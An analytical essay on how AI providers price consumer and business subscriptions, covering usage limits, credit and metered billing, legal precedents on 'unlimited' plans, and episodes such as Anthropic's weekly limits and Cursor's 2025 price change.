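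Members' total time online rose from about 1.6 million hours a day in the autumn of 1996 to more than 4 million in January 1997. Membership grew from a little over 6 million to about 8 million, which explains only a small part of the increase. The average member's use roughly doubled, from 15 to 30 minutes a day. At the old prices, 30 minutes a day would have cost about $39 a month.

AOL didn't have enough modems and telephone lines to meet this demand. Many members heard busy signals when they tried to connect, and some sued. State attorneys general pressed the company into offering refunds. AOL reduced its advertising and increased its planned spending on new capacity to $350 million.

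If AOL had budgeted for the flat fee using its members' metered hours, it would have expected about half the use per person that it got. The totals don't show how much of the growth came from existing members staying online longer and how much from heavier users joining, but AOL needed the extra capacity either way. An AI provider that moves metered customers to a flat fee faces the same problem, but its plan can include an allowance that limits how much each subscriber can cost, which AOL's plan lacked.

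### Which AI plans people buy and keep

OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers across Go, Plus and Pro in February 2026, according to Sacra. Only a minority could have had Pro, which cost $200 a month at the time. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter, or $1.9 billion a month. If all of that had come from 50 million subscribers, they would have paid an average of $38 a month, and fewer than one in five could have been paying $200. Sacra also reports that businesses now supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue. If they supplied half of it that quarter, fewer than one in ten subscribers could have had Pro. The true share must be lower still, because the other subscribers were paying too.

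About 40 million smaller customers accounted for 26% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, according to Sacra. They spent roughly $230 each on average, close to the $240 that a year of Claude Pro costs when paid monthly. The average isn't enough to determine which plans they had, because the group includes developers and small businesses and many customers joined partway through the year. But a customer who keeps Max for a year pays $1,200, so for each such customer, several others must have spent well under $230.

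These figures fit PNC's finding that most households paying for AI spend $20 a month. There is less evidence on upgrades. YipitData's receipts show that about a fifth of Cursor subscribers had also paid for one of the larger Claude plans, but some of them may have started on a large plan. Urban upgraded from $20 plans to a $200 one because the small plans kept running out.

Cancellation rates matter as much as the number of new subscribers. If the same share of subscribers cancels every month, then:

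earnings per subscriber = monthly fee minus monthly serving cost, divided by the monthly cancellation rate

If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 20 months, so a plan that earns $10 a month per subscriber after serving costs earns $200 in total from each one. If 10% cancel, it earns $100. A provider would need the cancellation rate for every tier to know which customers are worth most, but none of the large companies appears to publish these rates.

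Anthropic and OpenAI make it easy to subscribe to their larger plans for a short time. Anthropic offers a discount for paying for a year of Claude Pro but sells Max only by the month, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*. OpenAI doesn't offer annual billing for Go, Plus or Pro. Someone with a large project can therefore subscribe to a larger plan and cancel when the project ends. Such customers probably use much more of their allowance than people who subscribe all year, so larger plans with high cancellation rates may also have high serving costs.

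Little direct evidence exists on what people would pay for each tier. OpenAI's early test of $20 and $42 compared only two prices, when ChatGPT did far less than it does now. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, offered Americans who used generative AI money to give it up for a month. On average, users would have needed $98 to do so.

That average doesn't justify a $98 subscription. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The question also covered all generative AI, including free services, whereas a subscriber to one company's service can switch to a rival. To set prices for several tiers, a provider also needs to know how values vary among people and how each person values one plan compared with the next, which an average doesn't show. In the earlier example, the large plan is worth $53 to the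 average person, but at that price only the heavy user would buy it, and the provider would lose $7.

### Business users on personal plans

Providers also try to separate businesses from individuals, but the separation is far from complete. In February 2026, 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products went to personal plans, according to Ramp data cited by Axios. That share would be higher if it included employees who pay for ChatGPT themselves, though Ramp's customers may not be typical of all businesses.

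Price could be part of the explanation. ChatGPT Business then cost $25 per person per month with annual billing, compared with $20 for Plus. If all the personal plans were Plus and all the others were Business at $25, the personal plans' 28% of spending would correspond to about a third of the users.

Heavy users have a stronger financial reason to stay on personal plans. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan charges $20 a month per person with annual billing, plus API prices for their usage, according to Sacra. An employee who uses $1,000 a month at those prices costs the company $1,020, compared with $200 if the work fits within Claude Ultra's allowance.

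Anthropic keeps businesses off its personal plans mainly by leaving out features that companies need. Its comparison page shows that none of the personal plans, including Ultra at $200 a month, has central billing or single sign-on, which lets employees use their company login. Enterprise plans also have audit logs, which record what employees do. These features need very little computing, and leaving them out makes a personal plan less useful to a large company without making it much worse for anyone else. This is the reasoning behind Mussa and Rosen's weakened cheap version. A small firm that doesn't need audit logs has less reason to change plans.

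OpenAI has since reduced the price difference. On 2 April 2026, it cut the annual-billing price of a standard Business seat from $25 to $20, according to oaoage. A standard seat billed monthly still costs $25, and premium seats cost $100 or $125. If a company commits to a year, a standard seat now costs no more than Plus, and by default OpenAI doesn't train its models on the company's data. Ramp's 28% figure dates from before the cut.

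## Usage limits inside flat-rate plans

Subscribers pay a flat fee for their plan, and usage limits cap how much each subscriber can cost the provider. Providers change the limits much more often than the fees. Between April and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made or announced at least ten changes to the usage included in their plans, while ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro stayed at $20 a month.

### Counting messages or counting tokens

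A *message cap* limits how many messages a subscriber can send in a given period. According to OpenAI, a standard seat on ChatGPT's business plan includes 15 messages a month to GPT-6 Pro (a chat mode that runs on GPT-6 Astra), and a premium seat includes 50 a week. Such a cap limits the number of requests but not the cost of each one. At GPT-6.2 Sol's list prices, 15 short replies of the kind priced earlier cost 13.5 cents, while 15 long reasoning answers cost $3.06. Subscribers can get more from each message by including a long document and several questions, but a message that only corrects a typo counts as much toward the cap as a request for a full report.

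In Work and Codex, larger tasks use more of the allowance. This follows the provider's costs more closely, but subscribers find it harder to plan around. OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to the much cheaper Luna. For both models, the number varies about ninefold with the task and settings. A task uses allowance even if the agent makes a mistake or never finishes.

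### Why plans have both a short limit and a weekly one

A five-hour limit controls peak demand, and a weekly limit controls total use. Suppose 1,000 subscribers each run an agent that can keep one chip busy, and a chip costs $3 an hour. The plan could limit each subscriber to 0.2 chip-hours in any five-hour window, 1 chip-hour a week, or both. The table shows the worst case, in which everyone works during the same five hours and uses as much as the limits permit all week.

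| Limits | Average chips busy in the busiest five hours | Chip-hours used in a week | Cost of those chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 168,000 | $504,000 |
| Five-hour limit only | 40 | 6,720 | $20,160 |
| Weekly limit only | 200 | 1,000 | $3,000 |
| Both | 40 | 1,000 | $3,000 |

Adding the weekly limit to the five-hour one cuts total use by 85% but leaves the peak at 40 chips. Adding the five-hour limit to the weekly one cuts the peak from 200 chips to 40 without changing total use. If a provider had to rent enough chips for the peak and keep them all week, the lower peak would cut its bill from $100,800 to $20,160 for the same amount of work.

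The short limit doesn't always prevent congestion, since all 1,000 agents could still start in the same minute. Subscribers can also shift their windows. In Work and Codex, a new window opens with the first message after the old one ends, so someone who plans to work from ten until two could send a trivial message at seven. The allowance would then renew at noon, giving the session two allowances instead of one.

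The usual way around a weekly limit is to open a second account. OpenAI restricted this in the autumn of 2026 by capping the number of paid personal accounts on one device, according to 新智元's *ChatGPT要和Codex抢额度了！奥特曼一声令下，12月Token全部合池* (2026), a Chinese news report. The cap doesn't count business, education or free accounts. Subscribers who stay within the rules may use up the week's allowance on Monday and then have to wait, buy credits or move to a larger plan.

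### Slower answers and cheaper models

Providers can also vary the limits with demand. *Why Claude Code is capping power users* (Sawers, 2025) describes Claude's five-hour allowance as shrinking at peak times. This moves flexible work to hours when chips would otherwise be idle. Users who can run an agent overnight avoid the restriction, while those who have to work in the afternoon get less for the same fee.

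Slowing responses for everyone at busy times also reduces costs, because larger batches cost less per token. Subscribers can instead get faster responses by using up their allowance sooner. OpenAI says ChatGPT's Fast mode uses the allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate, so subscribers who always leave it on get 40% as much work from the plan as they would at standard speed.

*Routing* controls the cost per token by letting software choose the model for each request. Since Luna's list prices in October 2026 were a twentieth of GPT-6.1 Sol's, sending 80% of short chats to Luna instead of Sol would cut their average price by 76%. Subscribers can often bypass the router by choosing a model themselves, but those who don't may get a weaker answer to a hard question without knowing why.

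Routing can also raise costs by increasing the use of reasoning models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began switching automatically between a fast model and a reasoning model. Altman said the share of people using reasoning each day rose from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. That December, OpenAI stopped switching free and Go users to reasoning automatically.

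Changing the default model works like a mild form of routing. In October 2026 OpenAI warned that some Plus and Pro subscribers might see GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, replace Sol among the preset choices in Work, though they could still select Sol manually. ChatGPT's voice mode used to switch paying subscribers to a smaller model when they reached their limit, but OpenAI ended that for Plus and Pro in September. Switching to a weaker model lets subscribers continue the conversation, but makes it less clear than a hard stop would that their allowance has run out.

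### Anthropic's weekly limits

On 28 July 2025 Anthropic announced that it would add weekly limits to Claude's existing five-hour limits from 28 August. *New Weekly Usage Limits for Claude Code Subscription Users*, a copy of the notice, gives two reasons. Some users were breaking the rules by sharing accounts or reselling access. Others were following the rules but running Claude day and night, which left less capacity for everyone else. Five-hour limits do little to restrain the second group, because an agent running continuously can use every five-hour window.

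Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Its announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), also mentions one user who "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". If that means at least $20,000 at API list prices, and the API margin was 75%, serving this user cost Anthropic at least $5,000, against $200 in revenue. Anthropic would need at least 30 of the light users in the earlier example, who each leave it $160 a month, to cover the loss.

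Many developers objected that Anthropic was punishing a large group for the actions of a few, according to VentureBeat. Whether that objection is fair depends on which plans the affected 5% of subscribers were on, and Anthropic gave no breakdown. That 5% could include most of the people on the $200 plan.

### Claude subscriptions in other companies' software

Late on 3 April 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that from the next day Claude subscriptions would no longer cover outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, a popular free program for running agents continuously. Subscribers could still use Claude through these tools if they paid separately, either at API prices or through a new extra-usage system. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Cherny's explanation: "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." He added that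 capacity was limited and that Anthropic was giving priority to people who used its own products and its API.

The rule controls utilisation. A plan that loses money at 20% average utilisation can't support software that keeps an agent working whenever any allowance remains. But the rule also gives an advantage to Claude Code, which competes with the excluded tools and can itself run for hours.

To soften the change, Anthropic offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, according to its customer email in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). It also offered full refunds and discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage, according to Noqta (2026). OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users' costs would rise by up to 50 times. That looks slightly high. SemiAnalysis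 later found that a fully used Claude plan was worth 20 to 40 times its fee at API prices, though the limits may have been different in April.

In May Anthropic announced a broader split. From 15 June, Claude Code and chat would keep their subscription limits, while automated and third-party use would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on the plan. According to The Decoder, this use would be charged at full API prices. For a subscriber on the $200 plan who did only automated work, maximum use would have fallen from about $8,000, by SemiAnalysis' June figures, to $200. The day after the announcement, Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that works with Claude, told its users that the details were "hard to parse".

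Anthropic paused the split on the day it was due to begin. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, automated and third-party use still counted toward the ordinary subscription limits. This appears to conflict with the April email, which had ended subscription use through outside tools. Anthropic's rules for Claude Code also forbid outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or sending users' requests through a subscription. Together, the three statements may leave subscribers unsure whether a particular tool was covered.

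OpenAI moved in the other direction in September, when it began a limited preview that lets Plus and Pro subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance in participating apps, with a separate limit for each app. This can increase how much of their allowance subscribers use, but not the maximum cost of serving them, because the apps draw on the existing allowance.

### Keeping Claude Fable 5 out of the plans

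The most direct way to stop an expensive model from raising a plan's costs is to leave it out. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 4.8. Paid plans included it only until 22 June. Free Press Journal reported at the launch that subscribers might then need to buy credits until capacity expanded.

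The plan was not tested on that date. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and subscribers regained access on 1 July. Anthropic then let them use up to half of their weekly limits on the model until 7 July and promised to make it a standard feature "as soon as capacity allows", according to Noqta (2026). Anthropic later extended the deadline to 19 July.

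On 18 July Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would stay in its $100 and $200 plans after all, and that subscribers could still use up to half of their weekly limits on it. Subscribers to the $20 plan would need credits to use it and got a one-time $100 credit. At Fable's list prices, $100 pays for about 98 answers with 2,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and asks why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. A month earlier, Tom's Guide had treated the planned removal as the first sign that generous subscriptions were ending, which proved premature for the larger plans.

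Willison also reports that many people lost sleep trying to make the most of Fable before the deadline. An expiry date can therefore work against the purpose of a usage limit, because it encourages people to do later work early, while the model is still included in their plan.

Anthropic applies the same terms to the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The half reserved for Fable is part of the weekly limit, and Fable uses it up faster than other models do. If the rate follows list prices, and Fable costs twice as much as Opus, half the limit covers a quarter as much work on Fable as the whole limit would on Opus.

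### OpenAI removes a five-hour limit and restores it

In July 2026, OpenAI instead removed the five-hour limits on Work and Codex after GPT-5.6 came out and demand rose. An OpenAI executive said that efficiency improvements had given users about 10% more usage, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026).

The limit returned for Plus subscribers on 25 August. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex and ChatGPT engineering, gave two reasons in a statement that tbreak quotes. The limit would spread the load on OpenAI's computers, letting the company keep the weekly allowance generous. It would also stop casual users from accidentally using up a whole week's allowance in one session. The first reason matches the worked example above. The second is also plausible, but a clear on-screen warning would address it without stopping anyone's work.

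OpenAI reset every affected subscriber's weekly usage on the same day (Goel, *OpenAI abruptly restores harsh 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus*, 2026). Its $100 and $200 plans remained free of the five-hour limit, though Sottiaux said that could change within a couple of months (Android Authority, *Bad news*, 2026). These plans have far fewer subscribers, so their peak usage may be easier to absorb. The exemption also gives Plus subscribers a reason to upgrade. The limit was introduced to manage capacity but has become a way to distinguish tiers. OpenAI lists "no five-hour usage limit" among the advantages of its premium business seats, and in October Anthropic dropped its own five-hour limit for verified accounts on the $200 plan.

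A month after restoring the five-hour limit, OpenAI announced a cut to the $200 plan's allowance. New subscribers would get less from 29 September, and existing ones could keep the old allowance for another month. OpenAI said the lower allowance would "reflect our increasingly efficient models". On 29 October it cancelled the cut and doubled the lower allowance to match the old one, which means the cut had been 50%. Better efficiency could justify a smaller allowance if subscribers could still do as much work, but OpenAI published no figures that would let them check.

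### One allowance for ChatGPT and Codex

Until the end of November 2026, Plus subscribers who had used up their Codex allowance could still use ChatGPT's reasoning models. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* explains that from December, Plus, Pro and Business plans were to have one allowance for both products, measured in tokens. Quick "Instant" chats would not count towards it. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, notes that heavy coding could leave less of the allowance for research in ChatGPT, and vice versa.

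A shared pool limits how much a subscriber who uses several products can cost the provider. Whether it saves the provider money depends on its size. Suppose a plan allowed $100 of ChatGPT use and $300 of Codex use at API list prices, and OpenAI replaced both allowances with a $400 pool. A programmer who used only Codex could then use $400 of it instead of $300, which could raise OpenAI's costs. With a $350 pool, the programmer would still gain $50 of usage, while someone who had used both allowances in full would lose $50.

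OpenAI's forecasts are consistent with a shared pool somewhat smaller than the two old allowances combined. It expected most users to wait for a reset no more often than before. *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged to TechCrunch that a small fraction of its heaviest users might reach their limits sooner. But OpenAI had not published the size of the pool, so subscribers could not tell whether their allowance was growing or shrinking. In early November, TechRadar's opinion piece *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* predicted that many paying customers would be unhappy with the change.

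### What subscribers can know about their allowance

Providers have a good case for limiting heavy use, since charging everyone more could drive away the light users whose fees subsidize heavy users. But that doesn't justify keeping the size of the allowance secret. Buyers who read that Claude Max offers five times as much usage as Claude Pro can compare the two plans, but they can't tell how much work they could do with either.

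A company that can measure what fraction of an allowance a subscriber has used must have defined the full allowance. Providers might still argue that any published number would mislead, because token costs differ between models and tasks vary widely. Publishing a number would also make it harder for them to respond to a sudden shortage of chips.

Providers can also measure usage incorrectly. In November 2026 OpenAI emailed Codex users that it had been undercounting usage from some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. After the correction, subscribers would reach their limits sooner at the same price. The email gave no figures, as Gupta (2026) points out in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*. OpenAI offers to investigate incorrectly counted usage on Pro plans, but according to its guide to Work and Codex, support staff can't look into why someone on a personal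 plan reached a limit early. Without the count itself, subscribers can hardly show that it was wrong.

Complaints on public forums show how usage limits affect people, but not how many are affected. In the *Feature Request* thread on OpenAI's forum, one Plus subscriber found the usage meter only after using about 96% of the allowance, days before the reset. The subscriber accepted that limits were necessary and asked only for a visible gauge. In another thread, *Codex allowance for ChatGPT Business seats feels much less durable than Plus*, business customers had to guess how their allowance compared with Plus, and one put it at 30% or 40%.

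Providers sometimes reset everyone's usage early, as OpenAI did in September to make up for a delayed launch, but even this can annoy subscribers. A reset most helps those who have nearly run out and does almost nothing for those who have been saving their allowance for later. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), from a website that collects criticism of AI, quotes a user who described wasting 80% of their remaining usage this way and admitted it was "a slightly entitled complaint". It also includes a person who said the five-hour limit had forced them to upgrade, and another who called the value of the $20 plan "insane".

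Some customers say they cancelled after usage limits changed. The AI Downside's *‘A Real Lesson in How Not to Treat Your Customers’* (2026) quotes a customer of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, who came back after a few days away to find that their past use already exceeded a new, lower limit. They cancelled that day, but said they would probably still be paying if Google had introduced the change more gently. These accounts come from a few self-selected customers, and none of the companies appears to have published how many subscribers left after a change in limits.

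The reversals are better evidence that limits can drive customers away. In 2026 Anthropic paused its split of automated use and kept Fable in its larger plans, and OpenAI cancelled its cut to the $200 plan. All three planned changes would have saved computing time, so the companies presumably expected to lose more by going ahead. But a reversal also gives subscribers less reason to believe the next announcement.

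### "Unlimited" plans and changes after payment

The closest legal precedents come from mobile phone plans, which companies sold with unlimited data before customers began to watch a lot of video. The US Federal Trade Commission sued AT&T in 2014 for slowing the connections of customers on unlimited plans, in some cases after only 2 gigabytes in a month. AT&T settled in 2019 for $60 million and agreed to disclose such restrictions prominently. TracFone had paid $40 million in 2015 over similar practices. The Commission alleged that TracFone had slowed or cut off data to reduce its costs, with no technical reason to do so.

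Neither settlement stopped companies from limiting heavy users. The problem was that the companies promised unlimited service and didn't deliver it. The same problem could arise with ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes any unlimited access on its Pro plans "subject to abuse guardrails". OpenAI can probably defend the word "unlimited" if those guardrails stop only resellers and automated copying of data, but if they slowed down a person who just chatted all day, the case would look more like AT&T's.

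Article 19 of the European Union's 2019 Digital Content Directive limits how a company can change a digital service after the customer has paid. The company can change a continuing service for reasons of its own only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason. It must tell consumers clearly and can't charge them for the change. If the change harms their use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable notice. Consumers can then cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless they can keep the old service at no extra cost.

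Anthropic gave a month's notice of its weekly limits but less than a day's notice of its April 2026 rule on outside tools. The refunds may have met part of the requirement, but the short notice would be harder to defend. A court would also have to decide whether a limit that affects fewer than 5% of subscribers is a minor change if it removes most of what some of them were using.

Courts in the United States and Germany ruled differently after Amazon added advertisements to Prime Video in early 2024 and charged extra to remove them. In 2025 a federal judge in Washington State dismissed a customer's claim on the grounds that Amazon's terms let it change the benefits of a membership. That December, a court in Munich sided with a German consumer group, ruling that Amazon needed its customers' consent to make the change. Courts could also disagree about changes to an AI plan's usage allowance.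 A provider would argue that the allowance is a benefit it can adjust, while a subscriber who chose the $200 plan over the $100 plan for the extra use would argue that the allowance is what they paid for.

Someone who pays monthly can leave before the next payment, so an unwelcome change costs them at most one month's fee, but someone who has paid Anthropic for a year of Claude Pro could have a smaller allowance for many months. If the directive's right to cancel applies, Anthropic has to refund the fee for the remaining time.

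## Charging by use with credits and tokens

With metered pricing, heavy subscribers who use up their allowance can pay to keep working instead of being stopped by a usage limit. The provider no longer loses money on its heaviest users, but those users face bills they can't easily predict.

### One month's bill under four structures

Suppose a light user asks for 300 short chat replies a month, and a heavy user does the same but also gives an agent 40 one-hour tasks. At GPT-6.2 Sol's list prices, a reply costs 0.9 cents and an hour of agent work costs $1.95, as in the earlier examples. The light user's tokens therefore cost $2.70 a month and the heavy user's cost $80.70.

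The table compares four ways of charging for this work. Prepaid credits come in $20 packs, and unused credits carry over to later months. The base fee is $20 and includes $20 of credits. The customer pays list price for further use, known as *overage*. The outcome price is 1 cent per reply and $2.50 per completed agent task, and the agent completes 36 of the 40 tasks. The last column shows the heavy user's bill if every agent task takes twice as many tokens as expected.

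| Structure | Light user | Heavy user | Heavy user, if tasks take twice the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token | $2.70 | $80.70 | $158.70 |
| Prepaid credits | $20, with $17.30 left over | $100, with $19.30 left over | $160, with $1.30 left over |
| Base fee with credits and overage | $20 | $80.70 | $158.70 |
| Payment per outcome | $3 | $93 | $93 |

Under the first three structures, the heavy user pays for the extra tokens, including $7.80 for the four tasks that failed. The provider profits from this use because, at a 75% API margin, the extra $78 of tokens costs only $19.50 to serve. With outcome pricing, the provider bears that $19.50 and earns nothing from the failed tasks, so it has to charge more for each success.

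Prepaid credits limit the customer's loss to the balance, although an agent that runs out of credits halfway through a task may leave nothing usable. Automatic top-ups, which OpenAI offers its API customers, remove that limit unless the customer also sets a cap. With a base fee, the light user pays $20, more than seven times what their tokens are worth, but their bill would not rise if their use doubled.

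The best-known example of pricing by outcome is Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom. Fin has cost 99 cents per resolved conversation since March 2023, with a minimum of 50 resolutions a month, according to Gupta's *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*. Suppose a shop has 1,000 conversations in a month, Fin resolves 600, and each conversation costs Intercom 20 cents to handle. The shop pays $594 and Intercom spends $200, including $80 on the 400 unresolved conversations, which earn it nothing. If the conversations become twice as long, Intercom's cost doubles to $400, but the shop still pays $594.

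Intercom therefore has a reason to keep conversations short and to count doubtful ones as resolved. Gupta warns of disputes over what qualifies, and found outcome-based pricing only in customer service, where both sides can check whether a conversation settled the problem. Consumer chats can't be checked this way, because someone who stops typing may have found the answer or given up.

### Seven types of pricing

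Gupta sorted published prices into seven types, using pages captured in mid-September 2026. The main sample was 52 products from the 50 companies on a Forbes list of AI firms, of which 29 had public prices. A second group covered 14 cloud platforms that sell AI services.

| Type | What the customer pays for | AI companies' products | Cloud platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid credits | A balance, spent as they use the service | 2 | 0 |
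| Pure metering | Units used, billed afterward | 7 | 11 |
| Flat fee per seat | Access for one person | 1 | 0 |
| Seat plus usage | Access, with extra use charged separately | 2 | 0 |
| Outcome | Each completed result | 1 | 0 |
| Subscription with a quota | Access and a fixed amount of use | 16 | 2 |
| Capacity credits | Computing, measured in the seller's own unit | 0 | 1 |

Many products combine several of these types, so the counts partly depend on judgement. A second person classified a sample of the products and agreed with Gupta on 8 of the 11 that had public prices. Under other defensible classifications, the share of subscriptions with a quota ranges from 45% to 61%, but they remain the largest group.

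Older software companies mostly kept their subscriptions and added usage charges for AI. Only one of the ten that Gupta followed, Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, moved an AI product from a flat fee to credits. Economic theory gives some support to combining subscriptions with usage charges. Gupta cites work by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin in which the most profitable contracts combine a fixed fee with a charge for use and earn a higher markup on heavy users.

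The survey covers advertised prices, so it can't show which structure earns the most. Gupta works for Stripe, a payments company that sells billing systems, and left Stripe out of the sample.

### How credits hide the price of a video

A credit can be money paid in advance, a share of a subscription's allowance or a unit of computing capacity. The price of an individual action is hardest to see when the credits come with a subscription:

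price per action = monthly fee ÷ credits included × credits per action

Google's AI Plus plan, for example, cost $4.99 in late November 2026 and included 200 video credits. At a hypothetical rate of 20 credits per clip, the plan would cover ten clips at about 50 cents each. If Google raised the rate to 25 credits, the plan would cover eight clips at about 62 cents each, and the advertised fee would still be $4.99. Credits also let a provider keep the savings when its costs fall, since the number of credits per clip doesn't drop unless the provider lowers it.

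Gupta suggests that this freedom is one reason credits are common where costs vary widely, as with video and agents. The survey includes no data on costs or margins to test this idea. Credits are also practical because one balance can pay for pictures, speech and video without a separate limit for each.

Synthesia, which makes videos with computer-generated presenters, replaced minutes with credits on its self-service plans in August 2025. Credits are harder to understand than minutes because customers need a conversion table to know what a credit buys. Synthesia's plans still had a separate limit on video minutes in September 2026.

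The image generator Midjourney sells a quota of fast chip time, so its charges follow its costs more closely. With the illustrative durations used earlier, an hour of chip time produces 360 images or fewer than four video clips. Midjourney also offers an unmetered "Relax" mode, which probably costs it little if the work can wait for idle chips.

The rules for unused credits also affect the price. HeyGen, another video service, lets customers carry credits into the next month, but Midjourney's unused fast time expires. Someone who uses only half of a quota that expires pays twice as much per picture as someone who uses all of it.

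### Who chooses how much computing an answer gets

A customer on metered pricing pays for computing that someone else controls. In Feng and Stiller's model, either the model firm or the cloud company decides how many times to attempt a question, and the other company can refuse to take part. The customer then decides whether to buy. The fixed price is the average of the metered bills for one attempt and for eight.

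In one test, Feng and Stiller ran Qwen3.8, an open model from Alibaba, on their study's 106 programming problems with its reasoning mode off. They assumed that the cloud company pays for the computing and receives half of the customer's bill. The amounts are per 1,000 requests.

| | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 106 | 50 | 69 |
| Wrong answers delivered, out of 106 | 8 | 16 |
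| Computing cost | $18.67 | $37.15 |
| Metered bill | $14.27 | $98.55 |
| Cloud company's profit, metered | −$11.54 | $12.13 |
| Fixed bill | $57.77 | $57.77 |
| Cloud company's profit, fixed | $10.22 | −$8.26 |

Under metered pricing, the cloud company loses money on one attempt and profits from eight, so it will provide only the eight-attempt service. Under a fixed price, it will provide only one attempt. The model firm receives half the bill and pays no computing costs, so it profits either way, and the result is the same whichever company chooses the number of attempts.

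The contract between the two companies can also prevent a sale. If the model firm pays the cloud company a fixed $28.89 per 1,000 requests, the metered bill for one attempt doesn't cover that fee, and eight attempts cost the cloud company more than it receives. Metered customers then get no service, although eight attempts would have earned the companies a combined $61.40. A company that owned both the model and the chips would provide the eight-attempt service.

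The extra attempts are worthwhile if the additional correct answers are worth more than the computing, the errors and the waiting. Ignoring errors and waiting, eight attempts create more total value than one if a correct answer is worth more than about 10 cents. But the customer also pays a higher bill under metering, and so gains from the switch only if a correct answer is worth more than about 23 cents. If it is worth 20 cents, for example, the customer gains $32 from 1,000 requests under metering and $37 under the fixed price, even though metering creates more value overall, because the companies keep the difference.

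If each wrong answer causes 50 cents of damage, the two thresholds rise to about 31 and 44 cents. Charging by use therefore suits valuable work in which mistakes are easy to catch.

These results depend on the assumed prices. With this model, if the cloud company's share is between roughly 39% and 60%, metering leads to eight attempts and a fixed price leads to one. The fixed price is also high, because it is the average of the bills for one attempt and for eight, while the customer gets only one. A competitor could offer one attempt for less than $57.77, which would make the fixed price better for customers than calculated here.

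### Token counts the customer can't check

A provider that charges by the token could raise its revenue by reporting tokens that the model never produced, or by making the model produce more than the task needs. Customers who know how the model splits text into tokens can check the count for visible text but not for hidden reasoning. Even a complete record of the reasoning wouldn't show whether less reasoning would have been enough.

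Feng and Stiller point to two papers by Artola Velasco and colleagues on these incentives. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* studies when providers profit from misreporting token counts and how to design billing that encourages honest reporting. *Test-Time Compute Games* studies how competing providers decide how much computing to use, and proposes an auction in which they compete on price and quality.

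A small exaggeration would be hard to notice. If a provider reported 1,100 output tokens for an answer of 1,000, the price at Sol's rate would rise from 1 cent to 1.1 cents. Over 100 million answers, the overcharge would total $100,000. Charging by the visible character would remove the gain from splitting words into more tokens, but the price per character would also have to cover the hidden reasoning. The provider would then earn less on questions that need more reasoning, much as it does under a fixed price.

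An incentive to overcharge is not evidence that any company does so, though mistakes do happen. In August 2025, Amazon cancelled the whole month's charges for its coding tool Kiro after a bug confused customers about their usage.

### Cursor's new prices and its apology

Before June 2025, Cursor's $20 Pro plan included 500 requests a month to other companies' models, and a request to Anthropic's Sonnet counted as two. Cursor said it dropped this system because the hardest requests cost "an order of magnitude more" than simple ones (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison suspects that Cursor was losing money on subscribers who had learned to fit more work into each request.

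On 16 June, Cursor replaced the request limit with a monthly budget of at least $20 of model use at API prices, according to its *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*. It also removed the limit on how many tools an agent could use per request. "Auto" mode, which chooses the model for the user, became unlimited, but many subscribers thought they had unlimited use of every model.

Cursor (2025) apologised on 4 July for not explaining its pricing change clearly and offered full refunds for unexpected charges since 16 June. Chief executive Michael Truell admitted that the company "didn't handle this pricing rollout well" (Gülen, 2025, *The $20 AI trap Cursor didn’t warn you about*).

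Users on Cursor's forum were mostly angry. One had given the agent huge amounts of text, believing use was unlimited, and said they had never come near the old limit of 500. Another found that four responses had cost $1.50. Others complained that Cursor had changed the plan in the middle of a month they had already paid for.

For a typical request, the new terms were less harsh than the reaction suggests. According to Cursor's figures, which a user quoted in the thread, $20 covered about 225 Sonnet requests, down from 250 under the old rules. The same $20 could instead cover 550 requests to Google's Gemini or 650 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, up from 500. Cursor said the vast majority of Pro users didn't run out. But the price of a Sonnet request with ten times the usual number of tokens rose from 8 cents, or two of the old 500 requests, to about 89 cents.

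In October 2026 SpaceXSI, which had bought Cursor in August, combined it with the Grok chatbot and X Premium in one subscription, as Moon (2026) reports in *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Cursor wird Grok Build* that the company renamed Cursor "Grok Build" at the end of November.

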